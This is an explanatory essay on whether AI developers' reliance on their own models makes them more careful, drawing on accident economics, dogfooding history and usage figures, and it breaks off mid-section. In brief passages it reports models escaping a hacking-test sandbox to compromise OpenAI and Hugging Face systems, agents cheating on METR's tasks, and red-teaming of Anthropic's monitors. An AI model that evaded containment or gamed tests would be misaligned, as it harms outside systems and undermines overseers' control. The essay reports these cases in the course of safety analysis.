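# Does relying on their own AI systems make developers more careful about safety?

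## What internal reliance is and how far it goes

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also use them to write much of their own software, check it for security holes and run experiments that help develop the next generation of models. This reliance might make the companies more careful, because a firm whose code and networks depend on a model is harmed when the model fails, and staff who work with it all day should notice its faults. It might also make them less careful, because a firm that can no longer work without its models has a reason to keep them running whatever their faults.

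The answer matters most for the newest models, because their developers use them before anyone else does. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this period usually lasts weeks or months. They give the example of Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills that Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. During this period there are no customers to complain, so any care about safety has to come from inside the company or from a regulator.

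Regulators don't see much either. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they have used each model. But neither specifies what a developer should disclose about internal use, according to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Anthropic makes a similar point in the summary of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which begins, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Even outside evaluators with good access can publish only part of what they learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D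 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, but METR remained free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

*Internal deployment* means a developer's use of an AI model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Charnock and colleagues note that several earlier papers count only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Their own definition covers any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the developer's research, development or core infrastructure, even if the public can use the same model. They include released models with good reason, since a released model can still damage its developer's code. *Reliance* means internal deployment on which the developer's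 own code, security or research depends, so it covers much the same work as their privileged tasks. A recruiter at OpenAI who drafts a job advertisement with the company's model is an example of internal deployment but not of reliance, because a bad draft would have few consequences.

### Code, security and research

Developers now give most of this work to *agents*, AI models that complete a task over many steps by using tools to act on computers. OpenAI's coding agent is called Codex, and Anthropic's models are all called Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives examples of each of the three main uses.

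In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, which cut one class of errors in the company's API (the interface through which customers' programs call its models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the errors would have stayed.

In the security example, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before the change can go in. When Anthropic ran the reviewer over its past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, and missed the rest. Since Claude also writes most of the new code, any blind spot shared by the writing and reviewing models will let a flaw past both.

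Anthropic has used AI agents for safety research. It gave a group of them an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, and the computing cost about $18,000. People had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized production models.

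That project was a demonstration, and Anthropic would have carried on much as before if it had failed. An episode from everyday work is a better example of reliance. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that was causing the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says such a job usually takes two to three days.

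### How much of the work the models do

The most detailed recent numbers are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on November 18, 2026. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that better models are only one possible cause, because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, perhaps after learning which ones aren't worth handing over.

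Success also depends heavily on the task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates for August to mid-October of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

The volume of use has grown faster than the success rates. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August, measured at the prices OpenAI charges customers rather than its own computing costs. By October the median was $2,400 and the 90th percentile was $23,000, though part of the rise may come from a switch to more expensive models. Running time also rose, and it doesn't depend on prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average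 of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day in October, whereas before June their total running time was below the research staff's own working time.

Staff outside research rely on AI too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that Codex is now the main AI tool in every department at the company, including Legal and Recruiting, and that it produces 99.8% of the text and code that staff generate with OpenAI's AI products.

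Other developers measure different things. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is a different measure from OpenAI's rate of success on delegated tasks. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). By October, Pichai had decided that the percentage no longer meant much and that Google would track productivity and quality instead, according to Fraga's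 *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA* (2026).

Pichai has a point, because all of these numbers measure use rather than dependence. A company could generate most of its code with AI and still go back to writing it by hand without much difficulty. What people have stopped doing is better evidence of dependence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Traffic in one of the main internal help channels fell too. One Anthropic employee reported not having written any code in about five months. And when OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. The question was hypothetical, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but such large answers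 suggest that people could not easily do without the agents.

People still direct the agents' work. In OpenAI's data for the six months before September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". METR, an outside evaluator with access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported a similar pattern in its *Progress Report* (2026). Agents did significant engineering work, including projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at tasks that required strategic judgment.

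### Motive and knowledge

The idea that reliance makes developers careful contains two claims, and people tend to run them together.

One claim is about motive. A person has *skin in the game* when they bear part of the harm if their own decision turns out badly. A developer that uses an unreliable agent on its own codebase has skin in the game, and so has a selfish reason to fix the agent. The other claim is about knowledge. Software companies have long used their own products every day, often before customers get them, a practice called *dogfooding*. By doing this, their staff find faults that no one thought to look for.

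A developer can have a motive to fix a fault without knowing that it exists, or know about it and have little motive to fix it. If an agent that watches training runs overlooks a slow corruption of the data, the developer will bear the whole loss and so has a strong motive to prevent it. But daily use won't reveal the fault, because a missed problem looks the same to staff as no problem. If staff instead notice how readily a model helps with breaking into other people's computers, they know about the fault, but most of the harm will fall on people who had no part in the developer's decisions, which economists call an *externality*. Knowledge can also come from people who don't depend on the model. Charnock and colleagues recount that a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's *monitors*, systems that review what agents do and flag suspicious actions, and found several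 new weaknesses.

The two claims also predict different things. If reliance makes developers more careful by giving them a motive, they should take the most care over harms that would affect them, even rare ones they have never seen. If it does so by giving them knowledge, they should be best at fixing problems that disrupt their everyday work, and they should give rare disasters no special attention.

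### Testing a model is not relying on it

Developers also learn about their models through *evaluations*, test runs that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. These often take place in a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places sandboxes in the research stage and calls for alignment tests and close monitoring of behavior in the separate stage of internal deployment.

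If an agent deletes a database during an evaluation, the tester records it and resets the environment, but if it deletes one that the company's engineers are using, they lose hours of work and perhaps their data. An evaluation therefore gives developers knowledge of a failure but little motive to prevent it. The knowledge also differs from what they learn through internal use, because a test covers only what its designer thought of. This matters especially for *misalignment*, a model's pursuit of something its developer or user did not intend, which can take forms no designer had in mind. When METR judged whether agents would attempt harmful actions, it drew on actual incidents, including some that companies had reported and some in which agents cheated on METR's own tasks. It put little weight on synthetic demonstrations of misalignment or on benchmarks that score a model's propensity to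 misbehave.

An evaluation can do damage if the models escape the sandbox. In 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI acknowledged in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that they compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. But the harm came from a test, not from work that OpenAI had entrusted to the models, so the care it took afterwards is at best indirect evidence about reliance.

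The boundary is less clear when developers use one model to grade another, as they increasingly do, because the company then relies on the grader's work. Some of the figures above depend on such grading. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads rests partly on ratings by Claude, and OpenAI's September figures use an AI classifier's judgments of whether agents had succeeded.

### What would count as evidence

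*Discipline* is the extra care a developer takes because of its own exposure, beyond what customers, the law or its own convictions would have produced anyway. It is hard to tell which care is extra. Anthropic's automated reviewer protects the company's own code, but customer pressure could be enough to explain it. The bugs it would have caught were behind incidents on claude.ai that affected paying customers, and any software firm that loses customers to outages has reason enough to want better bug detection.

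The effort OpenAI's researchers put into safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, by the company's own rough tally. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving over from other work, and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident, according to EconoTimes. That incident hurt OpenAI, but it also publicly hurt another company, so the total doesn't show how much of the increase OpenAI's own losses would have caused by themselves. Legal requirements also make the cause harder to identify. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code all require developers to make and carry out plans for managing the risks of internal use, as Maheshwari and colleagues set out, so a safeguard introduced in 2026 may owe more to legal compliance than to problems in the developer's own engineering work.

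In a convincing case, therefore, a model that customers don't yet have would cause trouble in the developer's own work. Before the trouble became public, the developer would add a safeguard that no law requires, and would keep it even though it slowed the staff down. The slowdown matters because a fix that merely helps agents finish more tasks is ordinary product improvement, which a company would want even if it cared nothing for safety. Evidence that reliance doesn't make developers more careful would be a developer that suffers from a fault, knows about it, and leaves the model running as before. Such cases will be harder to find, because so much of what outsiders learn about internal use comes from the developers themselves, and a company has little reason to publish a fault it noticed and left alone.

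## When bearing the harm makes a developer careful

How careful a developer is should depend on what share of the harm from its model it bears itself, and economists who study accidents have a simple way to work out the effect.

### How much care is worth paying for

Suppose a developer spends x on care, such as longer testing, better monitors or a slower rollout. Spending more lowers p(x), the probability of an accident that would do total harm H. The best choice for society is the x that minimises x + p(x)·H, the cost of care plus the expected harm. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the same sum to define the efficient level of care. A developer that bears only a share s of the harm will instead minimise x + s·p(x)·H.

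Suppose an accident would do $1,000 million of harm and has a 10% chance of happening if the developer takes no care. Each $10 million spent on care cuts the remaining probability by about 63%, so spending x million dollars lowers it to p(x) = 0.10·e^(−x/10). If the developer bears a share s of the harm, setting the derivative of its expected costs to zero gives x = 10·ln(10s). The figures are invented, so only the pattern matters.

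| Developer's share of the harm (s) | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Total cost to society (care plus expected harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $23.0 million | 1% | $33.0 million |
| 0.5 | $16.1 million | 2% | $36.1 million |
| 0.2 | $6.9 million | 5% | $56.9 million |
| 0.1 or less | nothing | 10% | $100 million |

In the bottom row, the developer bears a tenth of the harm and spends nothing on care. Its first dollar of care would prevent ten dollars of expected harm but save the developer only one dollar, so it gains nothing by spending it. The other nine dollars would go to people who have no say in the decision. Above this threshold, bearing a modest share of the harm makes the developer much more careful. A developer that bears half the harm comes within about $3 million of the best result for society.

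Like reliance, legal liability and the risk of losing customers raise s. Customers give a developer some reason to be careful even when accidents don't harm it directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies AI to competing businesses, which bear all the losses when the AI makes errors. The supplier still invests in safety, because the businesses will pay higher fees for a safer product. But it may invest too little, because bargaining over those fees leaves it with only part of the benefit. A developer that uses its own AI keeps the whole benefit of that use, so reliance should reduce this underinvestment somewhat. The paper covers routine errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes.

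How much reliance increases a developer's spending on care depends on how much of the harm customers and courts already make it bear. In the example, if the developer already bears a 0.1 share and reliance raises that to 0.2, spending rises from nothing to $6.9 million. If it already bears 0.9, the same increase adds only about $1.1 million. So reliance could matter most before release, when a model has no customers, as long as the developer's own losses are a large enough share of the total to pass the threshold for spending on care.

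A developer can also bear all the harm and still take too little care because it misjudges the risk. Suppose it believes the chance of the accident without any care is 2%, when it is really 10%. It will then spend $6.9 million on care, the same as a developer with accurate beliefs that bears a fifth of the harm. It will think it has cut the risk to 1%, the right level, but the real risk will be 5%. A developer that underestimates the risk this much and also bears only a fifth of the harm will spend nothing.

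### Losses larger than the company

Even if a court holds a company liable for all the harm it causes, the company can't pay more than it owns. Shavell called this the *judgment-proof problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment like a $30,000 one. In one of Shavell's examples, an electric utility worth $200 million runs a nuclear plant that could do $1 billion of harm. Its share of the harm is 0.2, and with the probabilities above it would spend $6.9 million on care.

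The share shrinks as the possible accident gets bigger. If the harm doubled to $2 billion, society would want $30.0 million of care, but the utility would still have only $200 million to lose and would still spend $6.9 million. The same limit applies to the damage a model does to its own developer, which can lose no more than its code, its network and its future profits.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, cites studies of environmental accidents that found strong evidence of this effect, but concludes that it mostly doesn't apply to AI, despite working for an AI insurer and arguing for compulsory insurance. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. In 2025 it would probably have bankrupted many AI start-ups, but Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all have paid. Trout also doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk,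 who run OpenAI and xAI, would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. The doubt about Altman and Musk is an intuition, not evidence, but the leading start-ups have grown a great deal since 2025, which strengthens the conclusion for accidents of this size.

The prospect of bearing the harm fails as an incentive for the largest harms. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. For 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion, several times the value of any company. No developer could pay for a harm on this scale, however much it relies on its own models.

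The threat of bankruptcy can also make a company more careful, because its owners would lose their future profits as well as their current assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which the effect depends on the most likely cause of bankruptcy. If that is an accident, the company may take more care than is best for society. If it is low profits, spending on safety makes bankruptcy more likely, so the company takes less care than it would if only the cap on its losses mattered. The start-ups in Trout's account were losing billions of dollars while racing for market share, which sounds more like the second case.

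Legal liability can be a stronger motive for care than a company's own losses. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing after an accident. In the worked example, any company with more than about $368 million would choose the full $23.0 million of care under such a rule, even though $368 million would cover little more than a third of the harm. By contrast, a developer whose agent corrupts its codebase suffers the damage whether or not it was careful. Compulsory insurance might also help by turning a huge but unlikely loss into a regular premium. But Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that it weakens the motive for care when insurers can't observe how careful a company is. Insurers would have trouble observing this for internal deployment, because outsiders know so little about it.

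### Relying less instead

The argument so far has taken the developer's reliance as fixed. But a company that is worried about its model's failures can also use the model less. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a company that uses AI internally and could suffer a security breach. The company chooses how widely to deploy the AI, α, and how much to spend on security, d. Its profit is

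(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)]·λαθ − d

Here θ is the AI's capability, μ is how ready the organisation is to use it, and λ is how severe the losses from a breach would be. The first two terms are the AI's value minus the cost of fitting it into the company. The third is the expected loss from a breach, which grows with capability because Choi assumes companies give more capable AI wider access to their data and systems.

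When λθ is greater than 1 and the AI is worth using at all, the most profitable level of deployment is α = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). If λ and μ are both 4, deployment falls from 2 to 1 as capability θ rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 2 only when capability reaches 9. A better model can therefore lead a company to deploy AI less, which Choi calls a deployment paradox. This is a form of discipline, because the company holds back a useful tool to avoid damage it would have to bear. The effect disappears if the company keeps the AI's access narrow, because the damage from a breach then doesn't grow as the AI improves.

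The developer's incentive to be careful also weakens if outsiders bear part of the loss. For example, at a capability of 4, a company that bears only a quarter of the loss would set deployment at 5, whereas a company that bears all of it would choose 1.

AI developers show little sign of this restraint, since their internal use of their own systems grew quickly through 2026. They may bear too little of the harm, but the benefits could also have grown faster than the danger, or their access controls could have kept up. The growth figures are consistent with all three explanations.

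### Skin in the game as a filter

Taleb and Sandis (2013), in *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, argue more broadly that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some of the damage, in any context. They apply this to using one's own product, saying that a cook should taste the food and people who repair helicopters should be ready to take random flights in them. They allow exceptions, since a barber can't cut his own hair and the maker of a cancer drug shouldn't take it unless he is ill.

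Part of their case is about people who hide the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a manager takes a cut of each year's profit until the first big loss. If the chance of a good year is F, the manager can expect F/(1 − F) good years before that loss, which is 9 when F is 90% and 99 when it is 99%. The manager's expected pay depends on that number and on the average profit in a good year, but not on the size of the final loss. The manager therefore gains by replacing frequent small losses with a rare enormous one, even if the owners end up worse off overall. This stops being attractive if the manager has to share the losses.

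Exposure to harm also works as a filter, so nobody has to work out in advance who is reckless. A bad driver eventually crashes and stops endangering other people, and a poor forecaster who bets his own money goes bankrupt. Taleb and Sandis add in a footnote that exposure works in the short term against people who knowingly hide risks, but only in the long term against people who fool themselves.

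Accidents can take a long time to remove careless developers. Suppose equal numbers of developers are careful and careless, with accident probabilities of 1% and 5% per round, and that an accident puts the responsible developer out of business. After ten rounds, careless developers would still make up about 40% of the survivors, and after fifty, about 11%. Fifty rounds take about a year if each lasts a week, but half a century if each lasts a year. There are also only a handful of leading AI developers, so chance would play a much larger part than it does among millions of drivers.

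Bearing the harm can remove careless developers, but only after an accident, so that removal can't prevent a harm that can happen only once. Exposure to the harm can still deter developers beforehand, but only if they see the danger. It won't deter those who fool themselves about the danger, and they are the ones it was supposed to remove.

Until an accident happens, competition may favour careless developers. In the worked example, a developer that spends $6.9 million on care instead of $23.0 million saves $16.1 million every round, which it can spend on building better models. It also has a 60% chance of getting through ten rounds without an accident, and by then it may look like the better-run company. Taleb and Sandis observe that companies with hidden risks tend to outperform others over short periods. They also accept that exposure may not be enough to reduce risk, and cite research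 on overconfident chief executives who invested heavily in their own companies and took more risk because of it. Their argument is therefore much stronger for a fault that crashes training jobs every week than for a catastrophe.

### Five conditions for discipline

Taken together, these arguments imply that reliance will make a developer more careful about a particular harm if:

1. the harm reaches the people who decide;
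2. it shows soon enough for them to learn from it;
3. they use the same version of the model as everyone else;
4. they judge the risk correctly;
5. fixing the fault costs them less than living with it or working around it.

Most of these are matters of degree, and the answers will differ from one harm to another even for the same model.

Reliance puts a developer's own code and network at risk, but many AI harms affect neither. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented to them. The victims bear that harm, and a developer could use its own model without suffering any of it. Some of the harm from a developer's AI may also fall on its rivals. Trout compares AI with nuclear power, where the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to a backlash against the whole American industry. Even when the harm does fall on the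 developer, it may not affect the people in charge. The engineer who loses a day's work to a faulty agent usually doesn't set the release date. Senior managers also tend to hold a post for only a few years, and Trout cites John Downer's work on catastrophic technologies to argue that this makes it hard to hold them accountable for preventing very rare accidents.

Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A crashed training job is none of these, because engineers notice it quickly and can usually find the cause. A security hole in code that an agent wrote may go unnoticed for years, and by then the company may have replaced the agent several times. When the harm falls on future generations, they can't penalise the company responsible, as *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI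 Development* (2019) points out.

Developers who use a different version of a model from their customers may learn little about the risks their customers face. Staff at an AI company may have a newer model than the public, fewer restrictions on what it will do, or extra monitors watching it. Fixes made while staff use an unreleased model help customers only if they carry over to the version customers get, and they may not. For example, Anthropic's automated code reviewer doesn't protect a customer who runs Claude without one.

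Developers who would bear the harm may still be careless if they misjudge the risk. They can learn from experience how often to expect common failures, but not rare catastrophes. Competition makes this worse. Trout argues that the company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably also the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. Even if every developer means well, the more of them decide independently, the more likely it is that one makes a disastrous mistake. A large personal stake doesn't prevent such mistakes either, as financiers who misjudged their own risks have found.

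The developer that bears a fifth of the harm can expect to lose $20 million if it does nothing. If it spends $6.9 million on fixing the fault, the amount that saves it the most, its expected losses fall to $10 million. That leaves it only $3.1 million better off, so it may not bother if the fix also slows its researchers down. It could stop using the model, but that gets more expensive the more its work depends on the model. Or it could look for a way to protect only itself. If it could completely protect its own systems for $5 million, that would be by far its cheapest option. But the chance of an accident would still be 10%, and everyone else could expect to lose $80 million instead of the $40 million they would lose if the developer had worked on the fault.

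## What everyday use reveals about a product, and what it misses

Software companies have practiced dogfooding, or using their own products, for decades, and their experience is a fair guide to what AI developers can learn by using their own models.

The name spread from Microsoft. In 1988 a manager there, Paul Maritz, sent an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood" to Brian Valentine, the test manager for a networking product, challenging him to get more people inside the company to use the product. The best-known early example is Windows NT, the ancestor of today's Windows. In 1991 its chief designer, Dave Cutler, insisted that his team run NT on their own machines. A book review on the blog jmmv.dev (2023) describes how this worked. Each day a few engineers in a "build lab" combined everyone's changes into a new version and gave it to the whole team. Early versions crashed a lot, and a programmer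 whose mistake broke the day's version held up everyone else, which was embarrassing.

When NT went on sale in 1993, reviewers called it too big and too slow, even though its developers had been using it daily. Cutler had chosen to put stability first and leave speed for later, although Bill Gates kept asking about speed because likely buyers couldn't afford high-end computers. The team had to deal with crashes every day, but the slowness mattered most to people with cheaper machines.

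### How use finds faults that tests miss

In a scripted test, a programmer writes down some steps and the expected result, and a computer runs the steps and checks the result. A test for a word processor might open a file, type a line, save it and check the saved copy. Suppose an employee leaves a document open over lunch, the laptop goes to sleep, the network connection changes, and the next save wipes out the morning's work. Nobody wrote a test for this because nobody thought of the combination. Writing more tests can only partly solve this, since 20 conditions that can each be on or off already give more than a million combinations. People doing real work run into the common combinations without having to think of them first.

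Developers who use their own product also notice problems that no test was checking for, such as a baffling error message or a five-second delay. Donald Knuth, who wrote the typesetting program TeX, concluded in 1989 that a system's designer should also build it, be its first heavy user and write its first manual. He wrote that if he had not done all of this himself, hundreds of improvements would never have occurred to him.

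Faults can also be fixed faster when employees use the product themselves. A customer who hits a fault has to decide that it's worth reporting and describe it without knowing how the product works, and then an engineer has to reproduce it on a different machine. An employee can often look at the logs, check what changed that morning and ask the person who changed it. Buytaert, who founded the website software Drupal, says in *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism* that when its developers are also users, they have plenty of incentive to fix bugs and the feedback loop is very short.

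Figures from Windows show how quickly defects can be repaired, and how repairs slow as a project grows. In *Windows*, a talk by one of NT's engineers, Lucovsky (2000) estimated that the 200 developers of the first version put about one defect a day into the shared code and took 20 minutes to fix it. By Windows 2000, 1,400 developers were adding about 15 defects a day and taking 40 minutes to fix each, or more than ten hours of repairs for every day of work. A single defect could hold up 5,000 people. Microsoft responded partly by separating the teams' code so that a mistake would stop only the team that made it, which made sense but also meant that fewer people suffered from each mistake. These defects stopped the system from being built or run, so they were about the easiest kind to notice.

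### Little of this has numbers behind it

Adam Moskowitz, a system administrator, once worked in a group where everyone had to run the latest version of the operating system they were developing. In 2003 he wrote in the magazine of the computing association USENIX that he couldn't prove this had improved the software. But he did notice that the group tended to believe users who reported a fault, usually because its members had already found it themselves.

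Most of the other evidence is similar testimony, largely from people whose products succeeded. Google's Eric Schmidt and Hal Varian, for instance, credited Gmail's success to months of use by most of the company's employees. Companies that used their own products every day and failed anyway have had less reason to write about it. A convincing study would compare products whose developers used them with similar products whose developers didn't, and count the faults that reached customers.

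The closest thing to a measurement is *Social dogfood*, a study by Dunne and Malone of Maynooth University, but it doesn't make that comparison. They wanted to help small teams decide where to spend their testing effort, though their data came from a large company's online system for messaging and video meetings. They classified about 2,000 defects, recorded over 22 months and 15 releases, by who found them, how serious they were and what type they were.

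Customers found 81% of the defects that turned up after release. This figure doesn't show that dogfooding failed, because it leaves out any defects that staff caught before release. Functional defects found by customers, meaning features that didn't do what they should, made up 77% of all post-release defects. Performance problems found by customers made up 1%, and security problems 0%. Before release, the specialist performance and security teams were the best at finding defects of their own type. Ordinary use was good at revealing broken features but close to useless for revealing security holes, because these don't disrupt ordinary use until an attacker finds them.

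Dunne and Malone recommend two weeks of internal use before each release, together with outside testers from varied backgrounds. They didn't test whether this would work.

### Staff are unusual users

In 2006 Warren Harrison, the editor in chief of the magazine IEEE Software, wrote an editorial on the practice, *Eating Your Own Dog Food* (Harrison, 2006). His best-known objection is that dogfooding taken to an extreme becomes "not invented here" syndrome, in which a company uses only its own products. *The Trouble with Dog Food* (Gilman, 2006) raised the same worry, that developers who never use a rival's product get a warped view of the market. At an AI company, staff who work only with their own models could come to accept a weakness those models share as inherent to AI.

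Gilman also objects that developers make a product comfortable for themselves, though they usually aren't typical of the people it's for. OpenAI's staff are far from typical. The Next Web reported that nearly everyone at the company uses Codex, compared with about 17% of outside organisations and under 1% of individuals. Expert users phrase requests well, spot wrong answers sooner and know which settings to change.

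Developers who use their own product also get used to its faults. An engineer who learns that an agent loses track of long conversations will start a new one every hour, and after a few weeks may stop thinking of this as a fault. Others assume a colleague has already reported it. Requiring employees to use a product can also hide whether anyone would choose it. In 2013, Yahoo's management learned that only a quarter of employees were willing to use Yahoo Mail for work. Ordering the rest to switch would have raised that figure without making the product better.

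Staff may not go through the same steps as customers. Microsoft's chief information officer admitted in 2008 that its employees had always upgraded from one test version to the next, so they never experienced the upgrade that customers did.

The most important safety problem that everyday use misses is probably misuse. Employees have little reason to ask their company's model for help with a fraud or a weapon, and those who do are normally running a deliberate test. Even if thousands of engineers used the model for years, their ordinary work would reveal almost nothing about how it responds to a criminal who keeps trying.

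### A fault that occurs once in a million sessions

Suppose a fault occurs on average once in a million sessions, and staff run 100,000 sessions before release. The chance that they see it at all is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000, or about 10%. They may need to see it twice before anyone suspects more than a fluke, and the chance of that is only about 0.5%. To have a 95% chance of seeing it once, staff would need to run about 3 million sessions.

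Customers would immediately see a fault that occurs once in every million sessions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one session a week, the fault would occur about 500 times in the first week.

A clean internal record is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If staff see no failures of some kind in 100,000 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). In a product with 500 million sessions a week, that rate would produce 15,000 failures a week.

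AI developers can run far more internal sessions than an ordinary software firm because their agents work around the clock, so some may well pass 3 million. But the calculation assumes that staff sessions are a random sample of everyone's. If a fault appears only when a distressed person asks for advice in the middle of the night, a billion coding sessions won't reveal it. Microsoft's researchers faced this problem with Windows. In *Predicting the Reliability of Mass-Market Software in the Marketplace*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2011) considered it impractical to reproduce the conditions of millions of users in-house, so they used data from test releases and corrected it statistically for differences between early and later users.

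The limited data suggest that as a product gains users, new defects appear at a slowing rate. *Deriving a Usage-Independent Software Quality Metric* (2020) found few studies of the question, but cites figures from the software analyst Capers Jones in which products with ten times as many users had two to three times as many defects. If that held at every scale, a product with a million customers would show 8 to 27 times as many defects as one with a thousand staff users, so the staff would have encountered between 4% and 13% of them. This is a guess at the order of magnitude, because Jones's figures stop at 100 users, but a separate study of a system with 4,000 to 16,000 users found a similar rate of increase.

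### AI faults that customers noticed first

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced this to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word.

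At the worst hour, on August 31, the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, while the bug was active had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Staff on the same servers should have run into it often. Anthropic didn't say which version its staff were using or whether they had noticed anything, so they may have been on different servers, or they may have seen bad answers and not been concerned. The second explanation is quite plausible, because Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude tends to recover well from isolated mistakes, and a person watching it recover might not have been alarmed.

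Anthropic had also relied too much on noisy evaluations, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It needed customers' help to isolate the bugs, and thanked them for their detailed reports in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page. Better scripted tests might have helped too. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who was struck by an apparent absence of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code.

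OpenAI had a similar experience that autumn. Customers complained that Codex was getting worse, but *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, with the Codex team, 2025) reports that the company's own use had given "no immediate evidence" of it. Among other steps, OpenAI moved all employees onto exactly the same setup as customers until it had resolved the investigation, so at least some of them must have been using a different one. The team found several small causes rather than a single large one, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer. That bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, so an engineer who ran 100 sessions had at most a 22% chance of seeing it.

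Having staff use the same setup as customers did not uncover every fault. An outside programmer, Fitch, traced another Codex fault to a release of October 1, 2025. Codex was running tools with different settings from those on the user's own machine, which could make them slow for no obvious reason. The fault remained after OpenAI's investigation until January, when Fitch reported the cause and a way to reproduce it. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. This suggests that outsiders can also get faults fixed quickly if they do the diagnosis themselves.

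### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

A second round of complaints about Claude Code provides the clearest evidence on whether staff and customers use the same thing. Nolan (2026) reported on the complaints in mid-April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in which it blamed three changes to the product and admitted that neither internal use nor evaluations had at first reproduced what customers were describing.

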